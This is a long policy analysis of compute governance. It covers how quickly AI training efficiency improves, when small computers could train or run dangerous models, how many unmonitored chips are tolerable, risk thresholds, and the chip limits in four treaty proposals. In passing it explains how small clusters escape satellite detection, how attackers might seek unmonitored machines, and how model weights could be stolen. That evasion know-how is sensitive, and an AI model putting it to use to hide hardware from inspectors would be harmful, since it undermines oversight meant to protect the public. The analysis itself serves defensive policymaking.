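All the rates above come from comparing models of very different sizes, and a method that saves a lot of compute in a large training run may save little in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the improvements in a small modern model with older techniques and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements included the change from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. Most improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

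After adding improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 times for the same period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to methods that help more as runs get larger. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3×10^16. They extrapolated the curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was far less than the largest runs used. They concluded that the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain (measured on a logarithmic scale).

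This could undermine the estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year. A fixed capability comes to need less computing power only when somebody finds a better method or better data. If measured efficiency rose mainly because developers used the same two ideas in ever larger runs, then much of the rise did not bring old capabilities within reach of small machines. A total gain of 100 times over 11 years is only about a factor of 1.5 a year, and at that rate the card in the example would need 25 years. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a similar factor of 1.6 a year for models of fixed size trained on fixed data, which would mean 22 years.

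I would be wrong to rest a policy on those 25 years, however.

None of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, about a three-thousandth of what the card could do in a year, but the extrapolation extends to 10^23 FLOP. The experiments also did not test better training data or post-training. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scher's figures track fixed score levels, so the growth of training runs cannot by itself explain them, although tuning for benchmarks can.

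### Who can discover the next improvement?

The trend would also slow down if new methods took huge computers to discover and governments restricted those computers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which the consumer card in the example could do in five days.

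The requirements are growing, though. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Barnett's figures cover only published work, and they leave out failed experiments and later checks at larger scale. Those checks can be decisive. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

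But someone who wants a dangerous model on a small machine needs only methods that work at small scale, which take little compute to test. Barnett suggests that strict limits on compute might even push researchers towards such methods. Limits on hardware are therefore unlikely to stop the decline unless governments also slow the research.

AI may speed that research up. Scher and Thiergart point out that improving algorithms is mostly intellectual work, which AI might take over relatively early. Ho doubts that this would lead to runaway progress, because researchers would still need large training runs to benefit from many of their ideas. Yet Ho gives about a 15 per cent chance to an improvement of five orders of magnitude in a single year once AI does the research, which would more than close the gap of four and a half orders of magnitude in the example.

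A single discovery could also suddenly reduce the compute required. The best precedent is the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate needed about 77 times less compute than the LSTM at the scale of 2017's training runs. Another jump of that size would shorten the 9.4-year estimate by four years and the 2.5-year estimate by one. Closing the gap through such jumps alone would take more than two of them. Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient kind of AI speculative, but classes its arrival as almost impossible to reverse. Such a jump can't be predicted from a smooth curve, so any policy based on one needs a margin for error.

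### The shorter route: running a finished model

An attacker who can get hold of a dangerous model does not have to train one, and needs only a machine that can hold the model and run it fast enough to be useful. The assessor should therefore estimate separately when a small computer could train a dangerous model and when it could run one, and plan for the earlier date.

Barnett argues that a dangerous model would be a problem for governments as soon as anyone had trained it, even if it were never published. Deleting it would not reassure them, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records of the training run, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, and the developer would be best placed to do so. A thief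 might also have taken a copy before any surveillance began. Barnett would prefer that nobody train such a model, but concludes that if one exists, governments should monitor how its developer runs models and watch for theft.

The argument is strongest between rival states, because each would have to trust the other's claim that it had kept no copy of the model. It is weaker as a prediction about lone attackers. Even if nobody can prove that a model is gone, a terrorist may not get a copy, and a company might guard its weights successfully for years. If the company fails to protect them, the delay in the table disappears for every machine that can run the model.

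At first, home computers might be too small to run a dangerous model. A model whose weights fill one terabyte needs about 40 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The card's owner could store each weight less precisely (quantisation) or keep part of the model in slower memory and wait longer for answers. Otherwise, somebody would have to produce a smaller model with the same capability.

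In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research institute RAND, measured how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones. Puri collected the scores of over 5,000 open models on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date and average score, Puri took the models that had scored higher by then and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. By this measure, the size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. If a dangerous capability followed the same trend, an equivalent of the terabyte model would fit on the card after about 19 months. That is roughly consistent with the lag of a year or less in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

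Puri's measure could overstate or understate the model size needed for a dangerous capability. The danger threshold depends on the smallest model that suffices, which may be much smaller than the size Puri tracks. But Puri accepts that developers may have tuned small models to do well on these benchmarks without making them equally useful. The best model in the data scored only 52 per cent, so the trend describes fairly modest abilities. The model size needed for a capability that depends on a lot of specialist knowledge might not shrink as fast.

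Puri also estimated the hardware needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri took the scale of each campaign from a real case and measured the compute needed to generate the text, images and sound with models of under 30 billion parameters. A single older data-centre chip or high-end Apple desktop chip could cover most of the range of estimates. Ten of the older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have covered even the highest estimates.

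These results show that the hardware is sufficient if the models are good enough, but Puri says nobody has fully proved that models of this size are. The results concern harms that add up, such as fraud and propaganda, so they are not evidence that one home computer could cause a catastrophe. Puri then ran the same calculation for legitimate work, including protein research, call-centre transcription and spam filtering. Each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit on computing power strict enough to prevent the campaigns would also block ordinary business and research.

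## Calculating how much leakage is tolerable

Governments can monitor a growing share of the world's chips without making anyone safer, so Scher and colleagues want old chips tracked as well as new ones. The world had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose one million of them are untracked, and governments track every chip sold from then on. By the time the world has 100 million, coverage has risen from 93 to 99 per cent, but the owners of the untracked million can still train anything they could have trained before.

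The number of unmonitored chips that is tolerable depends on how many an attacker needs, and on whether attackers use whatever machine is at hand or seek out an unmonitored one. The inputs in the examples below are illustrative unless they come with a source.

### When a catastrophe takes many chips

Suppose a dangerous training run needs K chips working together, and there are 14 million chips in total. Leakage is harmless if fewer than K chips go unmonitored, because that is too few for the run. If K is a million, 93 per cent coverage is enough, and raising it to 99 per cent gains nothing. If K is 10,000, 99 per cent coverage still leaves 140,000 chips unmonitored, and coverage has to reach 99.93 per cent to rule the run out.

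Above K, one group may be enough, but it first has to acquire the chips. If the 140,000 were scattered in lots of 100, the group would have to buy or steal 100 lots without attracting attention. Inspectors can look for people collecting chips even if they can't find every chip.

K also depends on how long an attacker can wait, since a run that takes three months on 10,000 chips would take a year on 2,500. Sixteen H100s that do 2×10^23 FLOP a year would need five years to reach 10^24, the size of run that Scher and colleagues want to ban. This is one reason they would leave clusters that small unmonitored. Better methods also reduce K. If the compute required fell threefold each year, a K of 10,000 would drop to about 120 in four years. Coverage of the same 14 million chips would then have to be 99.999 per cent, and soon afterwards a single machine would be enough for the run.

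### When one machine is enough

Once one machine is enough, no amount of leakage is completely harmless, and an assessor has to work with probabilities. Let N be the number of machines capable of causing a catastrophe and c the coverage, so that N(1 − c) machines are uncovered. Let w be the chance that someone uses a given uncovered machine for an attempt in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes per year is then

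λ = N × (1 − c) × w × s

Each uncovered machine has a chance of 1 − ws of getting through the year without causing a catastrophe. If the machines are independent of one another, the chance that all of them do is (1 − ws) multiplied by itself N(1 − c) times. When ws is small, this is almost exactly e^(−λ), so

yearly risk = 1 − e^(−λ)

Suppose a billion machines are capable, w is one in ten million and s is one in ten. Without monitoring, the world could expect ten catastrophes a year. Reducing the yearly risk to 1 per cent means reducing λ to about 0.01, which requires 99.9 per cent coverage. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent over a century requires 99.999 per cent coverage. With only 100,000 capable machines, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent even if nobody monitors any of them.

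| Capable machines | Yearly risk without monitoring | Coverage needed for 1% a year | Coverage needed for 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | None | 90% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

The required coverage varies a great deal, but for a given risk target, the number of machines that can safely go unmonitored is the same in every row. This number is the target for λ divided by ws, or a million machines for a risk of 1 per cent a year and 10,000 for 1 per cent a century. An assessor who knows w and s can therefore calculate the tolerable leakage first and then convert it to a coverage percentage.

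Incomplete coverage still delays a catastrophe. With a billion capable machines, the average time until a catastrophe is about five weeks without monitoring, one year at 90 per cent coverage and ten years at 99 per cent. Ten years may be long enough to develop a vaccine or harden a power grid. But if the harm is irreversible and no defence is being prepared, incomplete coverage only postpones it.

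### When attackers look for gaps

The formula assumes that attackers are no more likely than anyone else to be using an unmonitored machine, but someone planning a catastrophe would probably look for one. Suppose each attacker can try n machines and needs only one that is unmonitored. The chance that all n are monitored is c^n, so the chance of finding an unmonitored one is 1 − c^n.

The table compares attackers who use the first machine they find with attackers who can each try 100 machines. The yearly risks assume 100 attackers a year (a billion machines times a w of one in ten million) and the same one-in-ten chance of success.

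| Coverage | Chance of finding a gap: 1 try | Chance of finding a gap: 100 tries | Yearly risk: 1 try | Yearly risk: 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Over 99.99% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% |

The first 99 per cent of coverage does little to stop persistent attackers, because they need only one gap. An attacker who searches 100 machines can expect to find ten unmonitored ones at 90 per cent coverage and five at 95 per cent, and either number is more than enough. At 99 per cent the expected number is one, and most searches fail only when coverage is higher still. If each attacker can search 100 machines, keeping the yearly risk to 1 per cent requires coverage of 99.999 per cent instead of 99.9.

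This is the strongest argument for near-total coverage, but it assumes that an attacker risks nothing by trying a monitored machine. If each such try instead carried a one-in-ten chance of arrest, the attacker's chance of finding an unmonitored machine before being caught would drop from 63 per cent to about 9 per cent at 99 per cent coverage. A government that could not monitor the last 1 per cent of machines might therefore gain almost as much by detecting people who were looking for them.

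Righetti's evidence on attackers' persistence, drawn from past plots, a survey of forecasters and other comparisons, suggests that about 32 per cent of people willing to work for a month on making a biological weapon would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. If trying a machine took a day, 100 tries would take over three months, and only about three attackers in ten would get that far. If the rest each tried just one machine, the average chance of finding a gap at 99 per cent coverage would be about 20 per cent.

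Lone attackers are often careless too. One study that Righetti cites found that 26 per cent of them told somebody specific details of their plans. But another found that arrests came an average of 1,900 days after the attackers' first preparations, which is plenty of time to look for a computer.

How easily an attacker can find the gaps matters as well as how many there are. Unmonitored machines forgotten in people's cupboards are hard for a stranger to find. But if the machines are all in one country that refuses inspections, or all use one old model of graphics card, the attacker knows where to look and needs one try instead of 100. Coverage of 99.99 per cent would then give much less protection than the table suggests.

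### Which inputs matter most

Without searching, λ is the product of the uncovered share, N, w and s, so reducing any one of them by a factor of ten reduces λ by a factor of ten. In practice, the inputs that matter most are the ones that could be wrong by the largest factor.

The least certain is w. Righetti estimates how often people would attempt to cause an epidemic by comparing this with other rare acts:

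- Records of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots suggest about two comparable attempts by science graduates in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million people a year.
- Publicly listed attempts by Americans to assassinate a president come to about 32 in 400 million person-years, or nearly 0.1 per million a year.
- Multiplying the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent gives a rough lower bound, which could be as low as 0.00002 per million.
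- Some experts and forecasters gave answers as high as 100 per million for science graduates, though Righetti suspects that some of them misread the question.

If each capable machine has one owner, the value of w used in the examples, one in ten million, is close to the assassination figure. At the lower figure of 0.01 per million, one million machines could go unmonitored at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, so covering 99.9 per cent of a billion machines would be enough. These figures are for deliberate attacks. If one owner in 10,000 ran a dangerous system carelessly, and one such case in ten ended in catastrophe, only 1,000 unmonitored machines would be tolerable.

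When w is this uncertain, using a best guess can badly understate the risk. Suppose a million machines are unmonitored, s is one in ten, and w is equally likely to be 10^-9, 10^-8, 10^-7, 10^-6 or 10^-5. The corresponding yearly risks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 9.5 and 63 per cent. Their average is about 15 per cent, while the middle value of w gives a risk of only 1 per cent. Nearly all of the average comes from the two highest values of w. Evidence that ruled those out would lower it to about 0.4 per cent, so it would be more useful than a better estimate of the middle value.

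Monitoring would itself produce some of that evidence. With a billion capable machines and a w of one in ten million, inspectors with 99.9 per cent coverage should catch about 100 attempts a year. If they caught two, w would be around 50 times lower than assumed, and 50 times as many machines could go unmonitored. But inspectors would see only the attackers who used monitored machines, and the most careful attackers might all use unmonitored ones. A government could measure how hard unmonitored machines are to find by paying testers to look for one, and recording how many machines they tried and how often inspectors noticed.

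The chance of success, s, is somewhat better known, at least for biology. Righetti estimates that roughly a quarter of the science graduates who could make the virus would also manage the practical side, such as getting the DNA and avoiding the police. Multiplying that by the earlier figures of 11 per cent for the laboratory work with an AI coach and one in five for an attack taking off gives an s of about 0.6 per cent. Using this figure instead of 10 per cent lowers the coverage needed for a yearly risk of 1 per cent from 99.9 to about 98.2 per cent. The value of s would be lower still for the devastation of civilisation, but could be much higher for an attack that needs no laboratory. Vaccines, DNA screening and policing all work by reducing s, and the trials Righetti proposes could measure how much an AI coach raises it.

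N is the easiest to count, because manufacturers know how many machines they have sold, but it can change the most suddenly. If someone compresses a dangerous model to fit on a gaming graphics card, N may rise a thousandfold within days, and almost all of those machines would then need monitoring that was unnecessary a week earlier. Regularly testing the best models that run on each class of machine may give some warning.

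### How a small yearly risk accumulates

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. For an annual rate λ, the risk over T years is 1 − e^(−λT). It passes 50 per cent after 0.69/λ years, which is 69 years when λ is 0.01.

Researchers have used the same mathematics to ask why we see no sign of other civilisations in space. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) argues that any species capable of space travel will almost immediately learn to engineer its own biology, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) turns this idea into a model with two parameters, one for a civilisation's biotechnology and one for its members' psychology and social behaviour. Their product corresponds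 to λ, and the civilisation's expected lifetime is less than 1 divided by that product.

Sotos estimated the first parameter from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Even with optimistic values for the second, the median survival time for human civilisation was decades to centuries. Because the yearly risk in the model is constant, the number of surviving civilisations halves with each median survival time. After 80 such periods, only one in 2^80, or about one in 10^24, would be left.

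Sotos's result shows how much damage a small constant risk can do, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Published papers can show how many people work in a field, but not how many of them could end civilisation, let alone how many would. The lack of visible aliens has many other possible explanations. Righetti estimates a 0.15 per cent chance each year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. At that rate, there would be an even chance of one within about 460 years. With AI coaching, that would fall to about 70 years.

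The assumption of constant risk is also questionable, because people respond to danger. If λ starts at 0.01 and better defences halve it every ten years, the total risk never exceeds about 13 per cent. The tolerable leakage therefore depends on how long monitoring is needed. With the earlier values of w and s, a total risk of 1 per cent allows 100,000 unmonitored machines if defences will take over after ten years, but only 10,000 if monitoring has to last a century. Anyone who defends the higher figure should be able to identify the defence that will be ready within ten years.

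### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The 1 per cent target in these examples is only a round number, and no authority has set a real one for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains that in aviation the American regulator sets the limit, not companies. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

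AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that these indicate whether a harm is possible but leave out much of what determines how likely it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that proposed red lines for AI are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 8 per cent for how well it had defined the risk it would accept. The company had described an AI that could enable a non-expert to build and use a weapon of mass destruction, but had not given a maximum probability, without which nobody can calculate how much leakage is tolerable.

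Other fields have set numerical limits on risk. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year and arrives at an acceptable extinction risk of between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The table applies these limits to the earlier example, with a billion capable machines, a w of one in ten million, an s of one in ten, and attackers who do not search.

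| Yearly limit | Basis | Machines that may go unmonitored | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Round number | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | British nuclear limit, "unacceptable" above this | 10,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1 million | British nuclear limit, "broadly acceptable" below this | 100 | 99.99999% |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's looser limit for extinction | 1 | 99.9999999% |

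With these inputs, monitoring alone could not meet Russell's standard, because no inspection agency will find all but one of a billion computers. Meeting it would require making attempts much rarer or less likely to succeed, or preventing ordinary computers from becoming dangerous.

The nuclear limits are also hard to apply here because they were not designed for the death of a large part of humanity. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, a person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 15 per cent of the world's population, or 1.2 billion people, adds only 1.5 in 100,000 to the average person's yearly chance of death, which is between the two British limits.

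*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that, in the long term, tolerances be expressed as probability multiplied by severity. That measure makes no distinction between that chance and 120,000 certain deaths a year. Some regulators would want to be stricter about the single huge event. They can set a lower permitted frequency for larger disasters by using an F/N diagram, described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which plots the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. Russell similarly urges governments, in an interview with NDTV, to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

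Another approach is to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it. British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. For monitoring, the result depends almost entirely on w. In the example with a billion machines, raising coverage from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent cuts the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If a catastrophe kills 1.2 billion people, the extra coverage saves an expected 11 million lives a year. Righetti values 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, so this would be worth some $90 trillion a year, most of the world's economic output. If w is a thousand times lower, the extra coverage is worth $90 billion a year, and the cost of inspecting all those computers becomes a serious objection.

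The public seems to want a strict limit on AI risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 extra years of life, and 80 per cent would delay advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. These answers show that people would give up benefits from AI for safety, but not how many would let an inspector examine their own computer, as near-total coverage would require.

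*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers cannot settle acceptable failure rates and that companies should not certify themselves. It calls for public deliberation before standards bodies turn the agreed rates into technical rules. A similar division of labour is sensible for monitoring. Engineers and intelligence agencies can estimate N, w and s, but voters and their representatives have to decide what risk to accept, for how long, and how much intrusion to tolerate in return.

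Aviation is a poor model in one respect, because most of the people endangered by a gap in one country's monitoring live in other countries. A government that tolerated 10,000 unmonitored machines would use up the world's entire allowance under the stricter of the two 1 per cent targets. An international agreement would have to set a total and divide it among countries. An equal division among some 190 countries would allow each about 50 unmonitored machines.

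## Setting a monitoring limit and finding the hardware above it

Before a government can count its leakage, it has to set a monitoring limit. A sensible limit is somewhat below its best guess at the danger threshold, to leave room for error. Lowering the limit brings more of the dangerous clusters under inspection, but also more universities, hospitals and small companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim, which estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Many of these hold ordinary servers, but someone would have to check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, so inspecting the data centres above 10 megawatts would be a job of similar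 size. A 0.1-megawatt limit would cover 14 to 43 times as many sites as the agency monitors.

If the limit is high, most people would hardly notice the monitoring. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, has the United States and China jointly track the world's AI chips, which some readers called Orwellian. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, replied that American law already treats the sedative Xanax this way. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspection, but few other people are affected. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. The comparison with Xanax is fair for companies like TSMC and Google, but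 less convincing for a university department with three AI servers, which some proposals would also cover.

### Four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Only four give numerical limits: the one by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Some limits apply to the total FLOP of a training run and others to the speed of a cluster. The table converts speeds into numbers of H100s, each rated at about 10^15 operations a second.

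| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
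| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

The strictest training ban, from Scher and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the loosest, at 10^27. Under the loosest ban, a licensed developer could still train a model with twice the compute of Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow, and 50 to 100 models had already passed their limit by the middle of 2025. They set it so low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will make future models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than today's.

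The limit on clusters is supposed to stop people from breaking the training limit on hardware that nobody inspects. Whether it does depends on how long a cluster just under the limit would take to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which a run requires a licence. If an H100 sustains 4×10^14 FLOP a second, or 40 per cent of its rated speed, a cluster just under Miotti and colleagues' limit of 100 chips would need almost eight years. A cluster just under Aguirre's limit of 1,000 would need only 290 days, so its owner could break the training limit without needing a licence for the cluster.

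### Why 16 chips?

Scher and colleagues explain their limits in the most detail. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first estimate the compute and give the agreement's technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no conditions. The technical body can allow exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

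Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. After that, they would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Sixteen H100s that sustain 4×10^14 FLOP a second each do 6.4×10^15 together, so the times are:

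- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 6.4×10^15 = 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ 6.4×10^15 = 156 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days for a run of 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips that run at half their top speed. On either assumption, the owner of an undeclared cluster could easily do the 10^22 run without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The 10^24 run is harder, but two years is not very long for a determined group, and they call it only "somewhat impractical".

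The margin is smaller for models that already exist. Developers have published the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and no agreement can stop people from running those. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP, to stop people from substantially improving it. But 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in six months at the slower rate and in about ten weeks at the faster one. Anyone who thinks the main danger is an improved version of a published model should therefore want a limit below 16 chips, or a lower cap on further training that is enforced some other way.

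None of these numbers would help much once the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model had leaked, because a cluster below the limit might be able to run it. Scher and colleagues say controls would then have to cover inference too, which would be more invasive. They also say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that nobody is using an existing one dangerously.

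They chose not to set the limit below 16 H100s for practical reasons. Very few individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. They also expect a limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce, and a lower one to be even harder. Owners might try to pool several small clusters, so the draft agreement counts chips as one cluster if they share a building or a fast connection, or work on a task together.

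The limit also has to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities. If the compute needed for a capability drops threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips has to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After two and a half years, it is below a single chip. If the compute drops tenfold each year, the limit falls below one chip in about 14 months. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep them there. Quick amendments help in responding to a sudden discovery, but they cannot make a two-chip limit enforceable, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that reduces the compute needed.

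### What inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the first two to remain solvable as dangerous clusters get smaller, although parts of both still need work.

In a monitored facility, inspectors can use cameras, power meters and checks on the chips, and can rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they are still unsure, they can have the power cut. Scher and colleagues hope that better security features will eventually let inspectors monitor chips in any location. They think the features would take two to five years to develop, plus another year or two to fit to existing chips.

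New chips are also fairly easy to follow because they come from few factories. Governments could track each one from the factory to its data centre or, if that failed, stop production. A few chips may still go missing in transit, which matters more as dangerous runs come to need fewer chips. If cruder chips became good enough, someone might also build a secret factory, but it would be larger and easier to spot than the clusters it supplied.

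Undeclared chips get harder to find as clusters shrink. A cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the water-cooled equipment that removes it looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel. A cluster of 100 has no distinctive features visible from a satellite or a drone, and its electricity bill looks like those of millions of ordinary businesses.

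The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's findings alongside the time each cluster would need to break the strictest and loosest training bans, again assuming 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip.

| Size of cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 290 days | Yes, and it is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it |
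| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 79 years | Much less often |
| 100 H100s | 290 days | 790 years | Hardly ever from physical signs |

To break the 10^27 ban within a year, an offender needs about 80,000 H100s, which outsiders would probably notice. Breaking the 10^24 ban in the same time takes about 80. The loosest limits are therefore the easiest to enforce, but they protect people only if nothing below them is dangerous. If a capability now takes 80,000 chips running for a year, and the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, the same year-long run will need 10,000 chips just under two years from now and 80 in a little over six. Governments can therefore rely mainly on detection from outside for only a limited time.

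The figure of 10,000 is approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that it comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Nothing in the sample lay between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might work down to about 3,000 or 4,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

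But deliberate concealment makes the figure too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and they say the range of what concealment could achieve is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues judge, without having tested it, that 100,000 chips are easy to find, 10,000 are probably fairly easy, 1,000 are unclear, and fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

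A better detector would not be enough to find small clusters, because false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. Suppose a million buildings could plausibly hold 100 chips and 50 of them do. A survey that flags 90 per cent of those 50 and only 1 per cent of the others would flag 45 buildings with clusters and about 10,000 without. Inspectors would have to visit about 220 buildings for each cluster they found.

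Governments have better tools on their own territory. They can order owners to report their clusters, read chip distributors' sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and protect whistleblowers. These methods don't depend on what a building looks like from above, although a smaller site has fewer employees who might talk. A 16-chip limit also simplifies inspections, because an undeclared cluster above the limit is illegal whatever its owner does with it. Enforcement against private companies might therefore work for clusters far smaller than 10,000 chips. Enforcement is weakest when a government hides its own cluster, because the people with the power to search don't want to find it.

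That is also why the order in which countries declare their chips matters. Scher and colleagues consider having countries declare clusters above 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to develop their methods, but it would also give anyone who wanted to hide smaller clusters time to do so.

### How many chips are already missing?

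Sales figures offer another way to estimate leakage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which are traced to the companies that own them. The unit is probably the H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation. The earlier leakage examples used a total of 14 million. With 20 million, each level of coverage would leave about 40 per cent more chips unmonitored.

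Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw about as much power as the largest data centre in the world, so a hidden stock of that size would almost certainly be spread out, for example across 100 clusters of 10,000 chips or 62,500 clusters of 16. Sales records may not show where chips are, even when their owner is known.

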